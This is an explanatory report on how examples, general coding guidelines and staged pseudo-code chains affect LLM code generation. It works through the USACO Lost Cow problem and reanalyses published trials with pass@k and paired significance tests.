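# Examples, general guidelines and pseudo-code stages in prompts for code generation: what each adds to a bare problem statement

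## The bare prompt and the three kinds of added help

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, can write programs from a description in ordinary English. That description, together with anything else the user sends, is the prompt. Some users send only the programming problem. Others add an example or a list of advice on good code, or split the request into a series that leads the model from a rough plan to a finished program. Researchers have tested all three kinds of help, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other, partly because they use the same terms for different things. For example, two teams can both report on "few-shot prompting" when one showed the model a different problem with its solution and the other showed a sample input and output for the function it wanted.

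In this report, a bare prompt is the problem statement alone, with at most a line on the format of the answer. Many papers call this zero-shot. A scaffold is anything a researcher adds to the bare prompt, or any sequence of prompts that replaces it, to get a better program. The three kinds of scaffold covered here are examples, general guidelines and staged chains of prompts.

### How a model writes a program

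A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. From the tokens it has so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, explain, each new token depends on everything before it and on nothing after it. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

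P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

For a program, the loop continues until the model produces an end marker. Software can then compile and run the code, as Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*.

In the formula, the model's own earlier output has the same role as the user's text. A plan the model has written therefore conditions the program that follows. A wrong line also conditions the rest, and it stays there unless the model later writes a correction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that a model's parameters, the numbers set in training, stay frozen while it generates text, so an example affects the output only while it is in the model's context.

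A model usually chooses each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. The same prompt can therefore produce a working program on one attempt and a broken one on the next. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *How to Ask the AI* that slight rewording can also change the answer. If two prompts are compared on only a handful of problems, any difference in their results may be mostly due to chance.

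Added text can affect the output only through this loop. It can supply a format to copy or information that the problem statement lacks. It can also give the model room to reason before writing code and a chance to catch errors.

### A bare prompt: the Lost Cow

One small problem, "The Lost Cow", can illustrate all the prompt forms. It comes from a 2017 contest of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), and *Enhancing Computer Programming Education with LLMs* (Wang, Zhou and Chen, 2024) reproduces it as an example in a trial of six prompts. Farmer John stands at position x on a number line and his cow Bessie stands at position y. He cannot see her, so he zigzags, walking to x + 1, then x − 2, then x + 4, and so on, doubling the distance from his starting point each time. The program must read x and y from a file and write the total distance he walks before he meets the cow. The statement includes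 one sample, with input 3 6 and output 9.

In the sample, he walks one unit from 3 to 4, then three units back to 1. He then heads for 7 but meets Bessie at 6 after five more units, for a total of 1 + 3 + 5 = 9.

The bare prompt is that statement plus, at most, a line such as "Answer with Python code only." A model that receives it has to work out the whole method while it writes the code. One easy mistake is to read the 1, 2 and 4 as lengths of successive walks, when they are distances from the starting point. With that misreading, the farmer goes from 3 to 4, back to 2 and forward to 6, and the program prints 7.

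This bare prompt already contains an input–output sample, because the contest's own statement does. The same is true of many problem sets. In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) give the model example tests as part of every statement. In *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024) instead read through their problem descriptions and removed everything that did not describe the purpose of the code, including examples. An added example has less left to contribute in *LiveCodeBench* than in the Khojah study, even though both papers would describe the starting point as zero-shot. *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports a "zero-shot" baseline whose prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, which is already a scaffold under the definition used here.

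### Four different things called an example

The terms zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt has one, and a few-shot prompt has as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. In that paper, a demonstration is another instance of the same task with its answer, such as a second word and its translation. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, quotes a passage from the GPT-3 paper that leaves open whether a model learns a new task from such demonstrations or recognises a pattern from its training.

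In programming, a demonstration is a solved-problem example, which pairs a different problem with its correct program. In a prompt for the Lost Cow, it might read as follows.

> A culture starts with a cells and doubles every hour. After how many hours does it hold at least b cells? Read a and b from cells.in and write the answer to cells.out.

```python
a, b = map(int, open("cells.in").read().split())
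hours = 0
while a < b:
    a *= 2
    hours += 1
open("cells.out", "w").write(str(hours))
```

This example adds a format to copy (read a file, write a file, no commentary) and a loop that doubles something, but nothing about zigzags. How much such an example can add depends on who picks it and how. Shi and colleagues used a search program that took the problem and the model's first attempt as its query, searched the other olympiad problems in the set, and put the closest matches into the prompt with their explanations and code. An example chosen this way may contain the algorithm the new problem needs, which a random one seldom will.

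An input–output example shows what the requested program should return for a particular input. Khojah and colleagues wrote two for each function, in the form "If the input is X, then the output is Y", and called this few-shot learning. Such examples mainly fill gaps in the description. The full description of one task is "Convert nanoseconds to a time in fixed format", which doesn't specify the format. The example shows that 4523605, with a time-zone offset of 3600, should become 01:15:23.605+01:00. It also overrides the unit in the description, since 4523605 gives that time only if it is in milliseconds.

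Input–output examples narrow the possibilities, but Li and colleagues call them an under-specification of what a program should do. In the Lost Cow problem, for example, the sample 3 6 → 9 rules out the misreading that gives 7, but a program that adds x and y also prints 9. A second pair, 6 3 → 17, rules out that program, because the farmer walks 1, 3 and 6 units and then 7 more before he reaches position 3.

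Wang and colleagues used "example" in another sense, to mean code that shows good style. In their one-shot prompt, the model first drafts a program for the problem. A second request then gives the model its draft and a piece of high-quality code, and asks it to refine the draft in light of that code. The high-quality code need not relate to the problem, but it can influence the program's names, layout and structure. Because the second request comes after the draft, it also lets the model review its work, which may fix a mistake or break a correct program.

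The last kind of example is one the model invents itself. In another of Wang and colleagues' prompts, the model writes a related but distinct example before it turns to the real problem. The example adds no outside information. It lets the model work through related ideas first, but the model may build its own misreading of the problem into it. If the model invents a frog that hops 1, 2 and 4 units in alternating directions, with each hop measured from where the frog has just landed, the example will lead it to the wrong answer of 7.

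### General guidelines, hints and fuller specifications

General guidelines are advice on good code that stays the same for every problem. Wang and colleagues used a list of eight. Two of them, in paraphrase, are:

- Prefer Python's standard libraries for common algorithms, and import nothing unnecessary.
- Consider running time and memory, but avoid premature optimisation.

The first guideline barely applies to the Lost Cow, because the program needs no library. The second barely applies either, because the positions lie between 0 and 1,000 and the doubling brings the farmer to his cow in at most twelve legs. Neither helps with the one place where a reader is likely to make a mistake. Guidelines are identical for every problem, so they cannot supply a fact missing from a particular one. They can set a standard of style or efficiency, and they can remind the model of a technique that some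 problems in the set need.

A problem-specific hint differs from general advice. For the Lost Cow problem, such a hint would be "Measure every turning point from x, not from where the farmer is standing." Wang and colleagues treat prompts like this as a separate strategy, which includes asking the model to list the corner cases of one particular problem. Shi and colleagues had people tutor the model in conversation, pointing out errors and giving minimal hints. In both cases somebody has to see where the difficulty lies, and that person deserves part of the credit for any success. We can't tell from a study that mixes hints with general advice what the advice does by itself.

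A fuller specification adds requirements, such as the function's name and parameters, the permitted range of the inputs, and the packages the code may use. Khojah and colleagues test the function's signature and the list of packages as two separate factors, distinct from examples. For the time-conversion task, the signature is `hydrate_time(nanoseconds, tz=None)`, which shows that the time zone is optional, a fact missing from the description. This kind of specification supplies requirements that the tests check but the problem statement omits, which even good coding advice does not do.

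### A staged chain

In a staged chain, the researcher sends several prompts in turn, and the model can see its earlier answers when it responds to each new one. *Code Generation with AlphaCodium* (2024) calls a method of this kind a "flow". The version in Wang and colleagues' appendix has six prompts, which ask the model to write pseudo-code (a plan in semi-formal language that a computer can't run), check its logic against the problem description, check it against the sample, translate it into Python, check the Python, and adjust the code to the required input and output format.

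For the Lost Cow, the first answer might be this plan:

```text
here = x, offset = 1, side = right, total = 0
repeat:
    turn = x + offset if side is right, x - offset if side is left
    if y lies between here and turn:
        add the distance from here to y, and stop
    add the distance from here to turn
    move to turn, double the offset, switch sides
```

Next the model works through the sample by hand:

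| Leg | Starts at | Heads for | Distance walked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 7, meets the cow at 6 | 5 | 9 |

The total agrees with the sample. Had the plan measured each walk from the farmer's current position, the check would have ended at 7, and the mismatch would have exposed the error before the model had written any Python. Only then comes the program:

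```python
x, y = map(int, open("lostcow.in").read().split())
here, offset, side, total = x, 1, 1, 0
while True:
    turn = x + side * offset
    if min(here, turn) <= y <= max(here, turn):
        total += abs(y - here)
        break
    total += abs(turn - here)
    here, offset, side = turn, offset * 2, -side
open("lostcow.out", "w").write(str(total))
```

The chain adds no new facts about the problem, since the sample was already in the statement. It lets the model work out the method in the plan and look for mistakes in dedicated steps, but it requires more generated text and more calls to the model.

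The hand check above is a self-check, in which the model reviews its own work without running anything. A model can write "the total is 9, so the logic is correct" even when the plan is faulty, because that sentence is also only a sequence of likely tokens. With execution feedback, a computer runs the program on tests and the model receives the results. Shi and colleagues' reflection method does this by giving the model the output from the sample tests before each new attempt. Researchers use names like "verification" for both, although only execution provides evidence from outside the model.

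A step-by-step instruction, or chain-of-thought prompt, is simpler than the chain. It also gives the model room to reason before it answers, but within a single prompt, without separate turns for checking.

### Counting correct programs

Many different programs solve the same problem. *USACO Bronze 2017 Open* (Choe, Kashyap and colleagues) solves the Lost Cow by sending the farmer back to his starting point after every failed sweep, so the sample answer is calculated as 2 + 4 + 3 instead of 1 + 3 + 5. Comparing a program's text with a reference solution would penalise this harmless difference. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) therefore counts a program as correct if it passes a set of tests, and most later work does the same.

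The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems that a single generated program solves with all tests passed. It is a special case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs passes. To estimate pass@k for one problem, Chen and colleagues generate n programs, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain no correct one. The score for a problem set is the average over its problems. With k = 1 the fraction becomes (n − c)/n, and the formula shrinks to

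pass@1 = c / n

Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of three problems, and 10, 5 and 0 of them pass. Then pass@1 is (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.0) / 3 = 0.5. The score also depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 programs for a problem pass, so pass@1 is 0.25, but pass@10 is above 0.9. A method that may try ten times and keep the best program therefore has a large advantage over a bare prompt that gets one try, however its prompts are worded.

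When a study generates only one program per problem, pass@1 is the number of problems solved divided by the number posed. A single program that passes by luck then raises the score by five percentage points on a set of 20 problems, but by only 0.6 points on a set of 164.

A pass also shows only that a program gives the right output on the inputs tested. The program that adds x and y would pass a Lost Cow test suite that contained only the sample. This is why contests keep a larger set of tests hidden, and why Li and colleagues generated extra tests for their own problem set. They altered existing inputs and kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions agreed on the output.

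### The problem sets, and what can distort a comparison

Six sources of problems recur in this literature. LeetCode is a website of exercises like those companies set in job interviews. USACO sorts its olympiad problems into four tiers, from Bronze to Platinum, and Shi and colleagues assembled 307 of them with 10 to 17 hidden tests each. HumanEval, by Chen and colleagues, has 164 short Python functions to write from a description, with an average of 7.7 tests each. CoderEval, by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), has 230 Python and 230 Java functions from real open-source projects, many of which depend on code elsewhere in the project. CodeContests, by Li and colleagues, has 13,328 contest problems for training, 117 for validation and 165 for the final test. The validation and final-test problems have about 200 tests each, and the training problems have about half as many. LiveCodeBench, by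 Jain and colleagues, collects problems from three contest sites and records the date of each. Its May 2024 edition had 511 problems.

The dates matter because a model's training data may include test problems or their solutions, which is called contamination. A model trained on the Lost Cow and its published solutions may reproduce one from memory. Its bare-prompt score then overstates its ability, and a scaffold has less to add than it would on a new problem. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand because public code repositories were full of contest solutions. Yu and colleagues had 13 engineers write new descriptions of existing functions. Once published, however, both sets of new text can enter later training data. Jain and colleagues instead keep collecting new problems, and test each model only on those that appeared after its training data ended. A sharp fall in a model's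 score at that date suggests it was trained on the older problems.

Easy problems distort results differently, by creating a ceiling. If the bare prompt already solves 98 of 100 problems, a scaffold can gain at most two but lose up to 98. Shi and colleagues already described HumanEval as saturated in 2024, with solve rates above 90%. A scaffold that shows no gain on such a benchmark may be useless, or the problems may be too easy to reveal its benefit.

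The kind of model matters as well. A reasoning model is trained to produce a long internal chain of reasoning before its answer. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) applies the term to models that solve contest problems. Each token of that reasoning enters the context and influences the program the model then writes, just as a plan does when a user asks for one. A bare prompt may therefore lead such a model to do much of the planning and checking that a staged chain spells out, so results from older models may not apply to it.

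## One trial that compared all three scaffolds

In July 2024, Wang and Chen of Mercy University in New York and Zhou of IBM Research published a trial that compared examples, general guidelines and a staged chain with a bare prompt. They wanted to advise programming teachers on how to prompt. Based on results from 100 easy problems and 20 harder ones, they recommended the problem alone for basic exercises, the chain for contest preparation, and problem-specific instructions for the hardest tasks.

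The trial tested four models that newer ones replaced long ago: GPT-4 (gpt-4-turbo) and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama3-8b from Meta, and Mixtral-8x7b from Mistral. With similar solved problems and textbook chapters in its prompt, GPT-4 solved 12.5% of the 307 olympiad problems that Shi and colleagues assembled. By August 2025, GPT-5 could solve 69.7% with the same kind of help, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). The trial is still worth examining closely because its appendix prints the prompts, so readers can see what each one changed.

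### The six prompts

All six conditions appear to share one system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's messages. It instructed the model to answer in Python 3 and to "include only the code, without explanations or comments". The bare prompt added only the problem.

In the one-example condition, the model refined its first draft using a piece of high-quality code as a reference. In the guideline condition, it used the list of guidelines instead. In the self-generated condition, the model was asked to write a related example along with best practices and ways to save time and memory, so it produced some of its own advice as well as the example.

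The chain consisted of six requests:

1. Write pseudo-code for the problem.
2. Double-check the logic against the problem description.
3. Verify the logic again with the sample input and output, which the user supplies at this point.
4. Convert the result into Python.
5. Double-check the Python.
6. Update the code to fit the required input and output format, which the user supplies only now.

Each request after the first included the model's previous response. Nobody ran the program during the chain, so steps 2, 3 and 5 are self-checks made without test results. The paper's main text lists seven steps instead of six, including one to verify "code logic" before any code exists. The sixth condition, all-in-one, put the chain's instructions into a single message, which the model answered in one response.

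The eight guidelines, in summary, are:

- Use Python's standard libraries for common algorithms, and import nothing unnecessary.
- Choose a data structure that suits the problem, such as a stack, a linked list or a tree.
- Use the `itertools` module for permutations and combinations.
- Use the `heapq` module, instead of a sorted list, when the program repeatedly needs the smallest or largest element.
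- Use functional tools where they fit, for example to store the results of repeated calls.
- Use the `math` and `random` modules to simplify calculations.
- Consider time and memory, but don't optimise prematurely.
- For number theory, use built-in functions and known methods such as the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers.

Seven of the eight guidelines name particular Python modules. None mentions corner cases, the input format or the danger of misreading the problem. This list therefore tests only advice about libraries and efficiency, and other general guidelines might do better or worse.

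### One hundred LeetCode problems

Wang and colleagues took the first 100 problems on LeetCode and had each model write one program per problem under each prompt. These are the accuracy figures, in per cent:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama3-8b | Mixtral-8x7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 98 | 97 | 94 | 75 |
| One example | 99 | 98 | 93 | 66 |
| Self-generated example | 99 | 88 | 85 | 66 |
| Guidelines | 99 | 97 | 79 | 75 |
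| Chain | 99 | 100 | 74 | 67 |
| All-in-one | 97 | 96 | 74 | 74 |

The two OpenAI models already solved nearly every problem with the bare prompt. GPT-4o reached 100% with the chain, but it had missed only three problems without it. No scaffold changed GPT-4's score by more than a point. Wang and colleagues concluded that the bare prompt is enough for problems like these, and they noted that the problems and their solutions are widespread on the public web pages that developers use to train models.

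The losses are much larger than the gains. Llama3-8b fell from 94% to 79% with the guidelines and to 74% with the chain. Mixtral fell from 75% to 66% with an example. A paired test can help judge which of these changes could be luck. It counts only the problems on which two prompts gave different outcomes. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes the usual version, McNemar's test, as the standard way to compare two systems on the same items. If a scaffold made no difference, each of these problems would be equally likely to favour either prompt. The p-value is the probability, in that case, of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

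Wang and colleagues did not publish which LeetCode problems each prompt solved, so the exact split is unknown. The totals nevertheless set limits on it. Llama solved 94 problems with the bare prompt and failed six, so the chain can have gained at most six. Since it solved 20 fewer overall, it lost at most 26. A split of 26 losses to 6 gains has a p-value of about 0.0005, and with fewer gains the p-value would be smaller still. The same reasoning gives a range for the other large changes:

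| Comparison with the bare prompt | Net change | Most even split possible (lost : gained) | Smallest possible p | Largest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b, chain or all-in-one | −20 | 26 : 6 | 0.000002 | 0.0005 |
| Llama3-8b, guidelines | −15 | 21 : 6 | 0.00006 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o, self-generated example | −9 | 12 : 3 | 0.004 | 0.035 |
| Llama3-8b, self-generated example | −9 | 15 : 6 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
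| Mixtral-8x7b, either kind of example | −9 | 34 : 25 | 0.004 | 0.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7b, chain | −8 | 33 : 25 | 0.008 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o, chain | +3 | 0 : 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Llama's losses with the guidelines and the chain are therefore significant however the outcomes overlap, but whether Mixtral's are significant depends on the overlap. GPT-4o's perfect score could easily be luck, while its nine-point loss with a self-generated example is harder to explain by chance. That loss gets little attention in the paper, although it is the clearest effect of any scaffold on a strong model in the LeetCode trial.

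The accuracy table contains 20 comparisons with the bare prompt, and chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05. A strict correction divides that threshold by 20, to 0.0025. Only the p-values for Llama's two 20-point losses are certain to fall below it.

The calculations above hold only if the percentages count solved problems. Wang and colleagues instead define pass rate as the proportion of test cases that a solution handles correctly, so a program that passes nine tests out of ten earns 90% of the credit. All 24 figures are whole numbers, as a count out of 100 problems would give, but rounding would also produce whole numbers.

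The paper doesn't break down the errors, so we can only guess why the scaffolds hurt Llama so badly. Llama may have memorized the solutions. Its score of 94% is remarkably high for a model of its size. Two comparably small models, the seven-billion-parameter versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder, each solved about 1% or fewer of the olympiad problems that Shi and colleagues tested them on. If Llama was largely reproducing published LeetCode answers, asking it to plan from scratch or rewrite a finished program could have led it away from a correct answer it would otherwise have given.

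A small model may also make mistakes at a steady rate, so that each extra stage adds another chance of error. A false correction to the pseudo-code, for example, would carry over into the program. But Mixtral kept its 75% with the guidelines and scored 74% with the all-in-one prompt, which contains the same instructions as the chain. Long instructions alone evidently don't harm every weaker model.

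Comparing the chain with the all-in-one prompt could in principle show whether separate turns matter, but the results varied by model. The chain scored four points higher with GPT-4o, two points higher with GPT-4, the same with Llama and seven points lower with Mixtral. Even the GPT-4o difference, with four problems gained and none lost, has a p-value of 0.125.

Wang and colleagues also measured code quality with Pylint, a program that checks Python code for style violations and common errors and scores it out of ten. With the guidelines, which were meant to raise quality, the score fell in all four models: slightly in GPT-4 (9.59 to 9.56), and more in GPT-4o (9.34 to 9.00), Llama (9.18 to 8.64) and Mixtral (9.05 to 8.04). The chain raised the scores of the two OpenAI models to 9.66 and 9.62 and lowered the other two. With self-generated examples, Llama averaged a perfect 10.00, which Wang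 and colleagues call an outlier, but its accuracy was nine points lower than with the bare problem statement.

Their last measure, time in milliseconds, is hard to interpret. They define it as running from the start of coding to successful execution and debugging. Then a chain of six requests should take far longer than a single one, but GPT-4o's time falls from 4,604 for the bare prompt to 4,371 for the chain. The numbers probably measure how long the finished programs took to run. Every scaffold lowered the time for every model, by up to 10%, perhaps because the programs were slightly more efficient or just because the test machine was slower on the day of the bare runs. The trial has no data on how much generated text or waiting time the chain requires.

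### Twenty olympiad problems

For a harder test, Wang and colleagues turned to USACO, whose problems they thought developers had used less as training data. They picked 20 at random from the years 2016 to 2023 and submitted the programs to the contest's own website, counting a problem as solved only if the program passed every test. They ran only GPT-4o here, and only the prompts that interested them most after LeetCode:

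| Prompt | Problems solved out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Bare | 6 |
| Chain | 11 |
| Chain, plus hints for the particular problem | 15 |

The trial's biggest gap is that it never tested examples or guidelines on the USACO problems, where the models had plenty of room to improve. It compared all the scaffolds only on LeetCode, where the strong models had no room to improve. The chain was the one scaffold tested on USACO, and it was chosen because GPT-4o solved all 100 LeetCode problems with it, compared with 98 with the one-example prompt.

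The Lost Cow, number 735 in USACO's list, was among the 20. Choe and colleagues give a worked solution to this problem, and GPT-4o solved it with the chain but not with the bare prompt. The hand check of the sample may have helped, since it can catch the mistake of measuring each walk from the wrong place. But Wang and colleagues don't print the failed program, so the paper doesn't show whether GPT-4o made that mistake or a different one.

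They describe all 20 problems as Bronze, the easiest tier, but at least three are Silver, the next tier up. Number 644 is about whether a farm stays connected as its barns close one by one, and Choe and Liu treat it as Silver in *USACO Silver 2016 Open*. Number 738, about pairing cows to shorten the milking, appears in *USACO 2017 Open Silver*, and the USACO Guide, a free training site, has a solution that sorts the cows and pairs the largest milk output with the smallest. Garries, Sheng and Agarwal list number 787, Rental Service, in *USACO Silver 2018 January*. GPT-4o never solved the first two and solved Rental Service only with hints.

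Shi and colleagues list simulation, complete search, sorting and greedy methods for Bronze problems, and add binary search, graphs and several other techniques for Silver. The 30% score for the bare problem statement is therefore not a Bronze score and should not be compared with Bronze results from other papers. The prompts can still be compared with each other, since all were tested on the same 20 problems.

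One of the chain's five gains seems to be a Silver problem as well. In number 739, Bovine Genomics, the task is to find which sets of three positions in a genome can distinguish spotted cows from plain ones. According to the USACO Guide, its own Python solution is too slow for a couple of the tests. GPT-4o's Python program passed them all, so it was presumably faster. If so, the chain improved more than the format here.

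The problem-specific hints raised the number of solved problems from 11 to 15. For one problem, Wang and colleagues asked the model to analyse the running time of its first program and suggest a faster one. For another, they asked it to list every corner case. These requests look like responses to an observed failure, such as a program that ran out of time on the contest site. The 15 includes the 11 problems that the chain had solved by itself, so the hints could only add to the total. A second attempt without a hint might also have solved some of the remaining nine.

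In Shi and colleagues' tutoring experiment, a human tutor gave hints on 15 problems that neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 had solved with any automatic method. With the hints, GPT-4 solved 13 of them and GPT-3.5 solved none. As with Llama's losses on LeetCode, a weaker model could not use help that a stronger one turned into correct programs.

USACO may be less exposed to contamination than LeetCode, but it is still exposed because its problems and official solutions are public. When Shi and colleagues tested their models on 36 problems released after the models' training data ended, every model's solve rate dropped to zero. They warn that newer problems are also harder and that 36 is a small number. Wang and colleagues did not split their problems by date.

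### How far twenty problems can go

The list of solved problems marks five of the chain's 11 as ones the bare prompt failed. The bare prompt solved six problems in total, so the chain solved all of those and five more.

If the two prompts were equally good, the probability that all five changed outcomes would favour the same prompt is

p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

which is just above the usual threshold. The exact test could not have given a lower value with five changed outcomes, because five to none is already the most extreme split. A sixth gain would have brought it down to 0.031.

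A less strict test would also be reasonable. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.031 for the same five problems. According to simulations in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the exact test has considerably less power than the mid-p version, so it misses more real differences. Since two respectable tests give different verdicts, the sensible reading is that the chain probably helped GPT-4o on these problems, but the evidence is thin and the size of the benefit is even less certain.

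A trial this small would often miss a real benefit. If the chain fixes a quarter of all such problems and never breaks one, a new set of 20 problems has only a 38% chance of producing the six or more gains needed for significance on the exact test.

How many problems would be enough? Suppose a scaffold changes the outcome for the better on 7.5% of problems and for the worse on 2.5%. The net gain is 5 percentage points, and 10% of outcomes change. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of a different kind of benchmark, has a formula for the smallest difference d that a paired test will detect 80% of the time, where c is the share of outcomes that change and n is the number of problems:

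d = (1.960 + 0.842) × √(c / n)

The number 1.960 comes from the 0.05 threshold and 0.842 from the 80%. Solving for n gives

n = 2.802² × c / d² = 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 314

A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 312, so the test needs roughly 310 problems. All 307 of Shi and colleagues' problems together would be just about enough. The required number rises quickly when a scaffold both fixes and breaks many programs. If 15% of outcomes change for the better and 10% for the worse, the net gain is still 5 points, but the test needs about 785 problems.

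The same formula can be used to calculate the smallest difference that a trial can reliably detect. With 100 problems, this is about 9 points if 10% of outcomes change. With 20 problems and a quarter of the outcomes changing, as happened on USACO, it is about 31 points, although the approximation is rough for so few problems. The observed gain was 25 points. A trial can still detect smaller differences, as the video audit notes, but it will miss them more often. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends doing this calculation before running an evaluation with a fixed set of questions, since the evaluation may not be worth running.

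Pairing already reduces the number of questions needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models and found that a formula that ignores the pairing required a median of 2.15 times as many questions. But readers can use the pairing only if researchers publish results for each problem. Wang and colleagues did so for USACO, and a similar list for LeetCode would have settled most of the uncertain p-values above.

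### What else changed along with the prompt

Each condition differed from the bare prompt in more than one way, so the trial would not have isolated the effect of examples, guidelines or stages even with thousands of problems.

The example and guideline conditions test how well a model revises a draft. Llama's 15-point drop with the guidelines may mean that the advice was bad for it, or Llama may have broken working programs because it was asked to improve them. The trial can't separate these explanations because it had no condition that asked for a refined draft without an example or guidelines. The printed request also has a slot for the draft but none for the problem statement. If the earlier message was no longer in the conversation, the model had to improve a program without seeing the problem it was meant to solve.

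Most researchers use "one-shot prompting" to mean placing a solved problem before the first attempt, and the trial didn't test this. Wang and colleagues say they tried several pieces of high-quality code and got stable results, but they give no figures. The 66% for Mixtral is therefore weak evidence about ordinary one-shot prompts.

The chain also had the advantage of letting the model plan before writing code. The system prompt demanded code only, so a model that obeyed it under the bare prompt had to begin the program at once, whereas the chain asked for pseudo-code first. Perhaps this planning accounts for the whole gain on USACO. If so, a single step-by-step instruction, without checks or separate turns, might have done as well, and it would have been a fairer baseline than a prompt that forbids explanation. The code-only rule may also have held back the all-in-one prompt, if the models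 responded to its list of planning steps with only a program.

It is also unclear how much of the problem the bare prompt contained. Wang and colleagues describe constraints and test cases in their methods section as something that general prompt engineering adds, but in their discussion they describe the approach without prompt engineering as including them. The difference could be decisive on USACO, where a program with correct logic fails every test if it reads from the wrong file. The Lost Cow program must read from `lostcow.in`, and the one for Bovine Genomics from `cownomics.in`. The chain supplied the format in its last request, so if the bare prompt omitted it, some of the five gains may have come only from giving the model the right file name.

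It is unclear whether people gave the models feedback during the chain. Wang and colleagues write that instructors or students evaluate each suggestion and give feedback, but the six printed requests are fixed and leave no place for such comments. On LeetCode, the chain involved 2,400 requests across the four models, so it seems unlikely that people commented on each answer. But USACO had only 20 problems, and people submitted the programs to the website, which displays the result of every test. If anyone passed on even a brief remark about an error, the chain was no longer a self-check, and its 11 solved problems are partly that person's work.

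Finally, each prompt had one try per LeetCode problem, at a temperature of 0.7. The paper doesn't state how many programs the researchers submitted for each USACO problem. With a single try, chance decides whether a problem that the model solves half the time is recorded as solved, and two runs of the same prompt would disagree on half of such problems. Ten programs per problem and prompt would have given an estimated success rate instead, and would have required 400 programs for 20 USACO problems and two prompts. Wang and colleagues also set a presence penalty of 0.6, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens that have already appeared. That is an odd choice for programs, which have to repeat their variable names.

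## Controlled experiments on examples

A factorial design can separate the effects that were mixed together in Wang and colleagues' trial. Researchers list the parts a prompt might contain, test every combination, and compare the prompts that include a given part with those that leave it out. The other parts are equally common in both groups, so their average effects cancel out.

### Thirty-two prompts for each function

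Khojah and colleagues ran a factorial experiment on 221 Python functions from CoderEval, after dropping nine others whose original human-written code failed the tests. They varied whether the prompt included each of five parts: two input–output examples, the function's signature, a list of available packages, a step-by-step instruction, and a role for the model to play. The 2⁵ = 32 combinations gave 7,072 prompts across all the functions. Half of these contain the examples, so the researchers estimated the effect of examples by comparing 3,536 prompts with the other 3,536. Three of the researchers wrote the examples by hand, aiming for one typical case and one edge case per function. The team gave every prompt to GPT-4o, Llama3-70B and Mistral-22B.

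In the first version of the paper, from December 2024, Khojah and colleagues used a single run. GPT-4o did best with the signature and the examples together, at 57.9% (128 functions), and worst with the step-by-step instruction alone, at 46.2% (102 functions). The journal version of August 2025 averages three runs, and the same two prompts scored highest and lowest, at 57.5% and 47.1%. The gap shrank from 11.7 points to 10.4, as is normal when luck affects the highest and lowest of 32 scores. The bare prompt can't have scored below the worst prompt, so the best combination gained at most 10.4 points over it, or about 23 functions. A prompt with all five parts did worse than one with only the signature and the examples.

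To separate the parts, Khojah and colleagues fitted a regression, which is an equation that predicts the pass rate from the contents of the prompt. With only two parts, it would look like this:

pass rate = b₀ + b₁E + b₂S + b₃(E × S)

E is 1 if the prompt contains examples and 0 if it doesn't, and S is defined the same way for the signature. Suppose a model solves 48% of the functions with the bare prompt, 53% with only examples added, 55% with only the signature added, and 57% with both. Then b₀ is 48, b₁ is 5 and b₂ is 7. The last coefficient, b₃, is −3 because the two parts together add 9 points instead of 12. A negative b₃ means that the benefits of the two parts partly overlap.

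In the real data, the signature significantly raised correctness in all three models, and the examples did so in GPT-4o and Llama3 but not in Mistral. Combining the parts brought no significant further benefit. The packages, the step-by-step instruction and the role had no significant effect in any model.

The result for Mistral doesn't rule out a small benefit from examples. The regression has terms for the parts of the prompt and their combinations, but the paper mentions none for the individual functions, which vary widely in difficulty. All three models solved close to 90% of the functions that need only Python's standard library, but only 31% to 41% of those that depend on other code in the same class. This variation adds noise that can hide a small gain.

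The examples also lowered code quality. Khojah and colleagues ran Pylint on the functions that passed their tests and counted code smells, signs of poor style or likely trouble. With examples alone, 71% of GPT-4o's working functions lacked a docstring, the short description at the top of a function, compared with 22% with the role, the step-by-step instruction and the packages. Prompts with examples or a signature also led to more of the serious smells, such as undefined variables and unused arguments. These prompts solve some hard functions that the others fail, and hard functions may need messier code, but Khojah and colleagues judge the differences too large for that to be the whole explanation.

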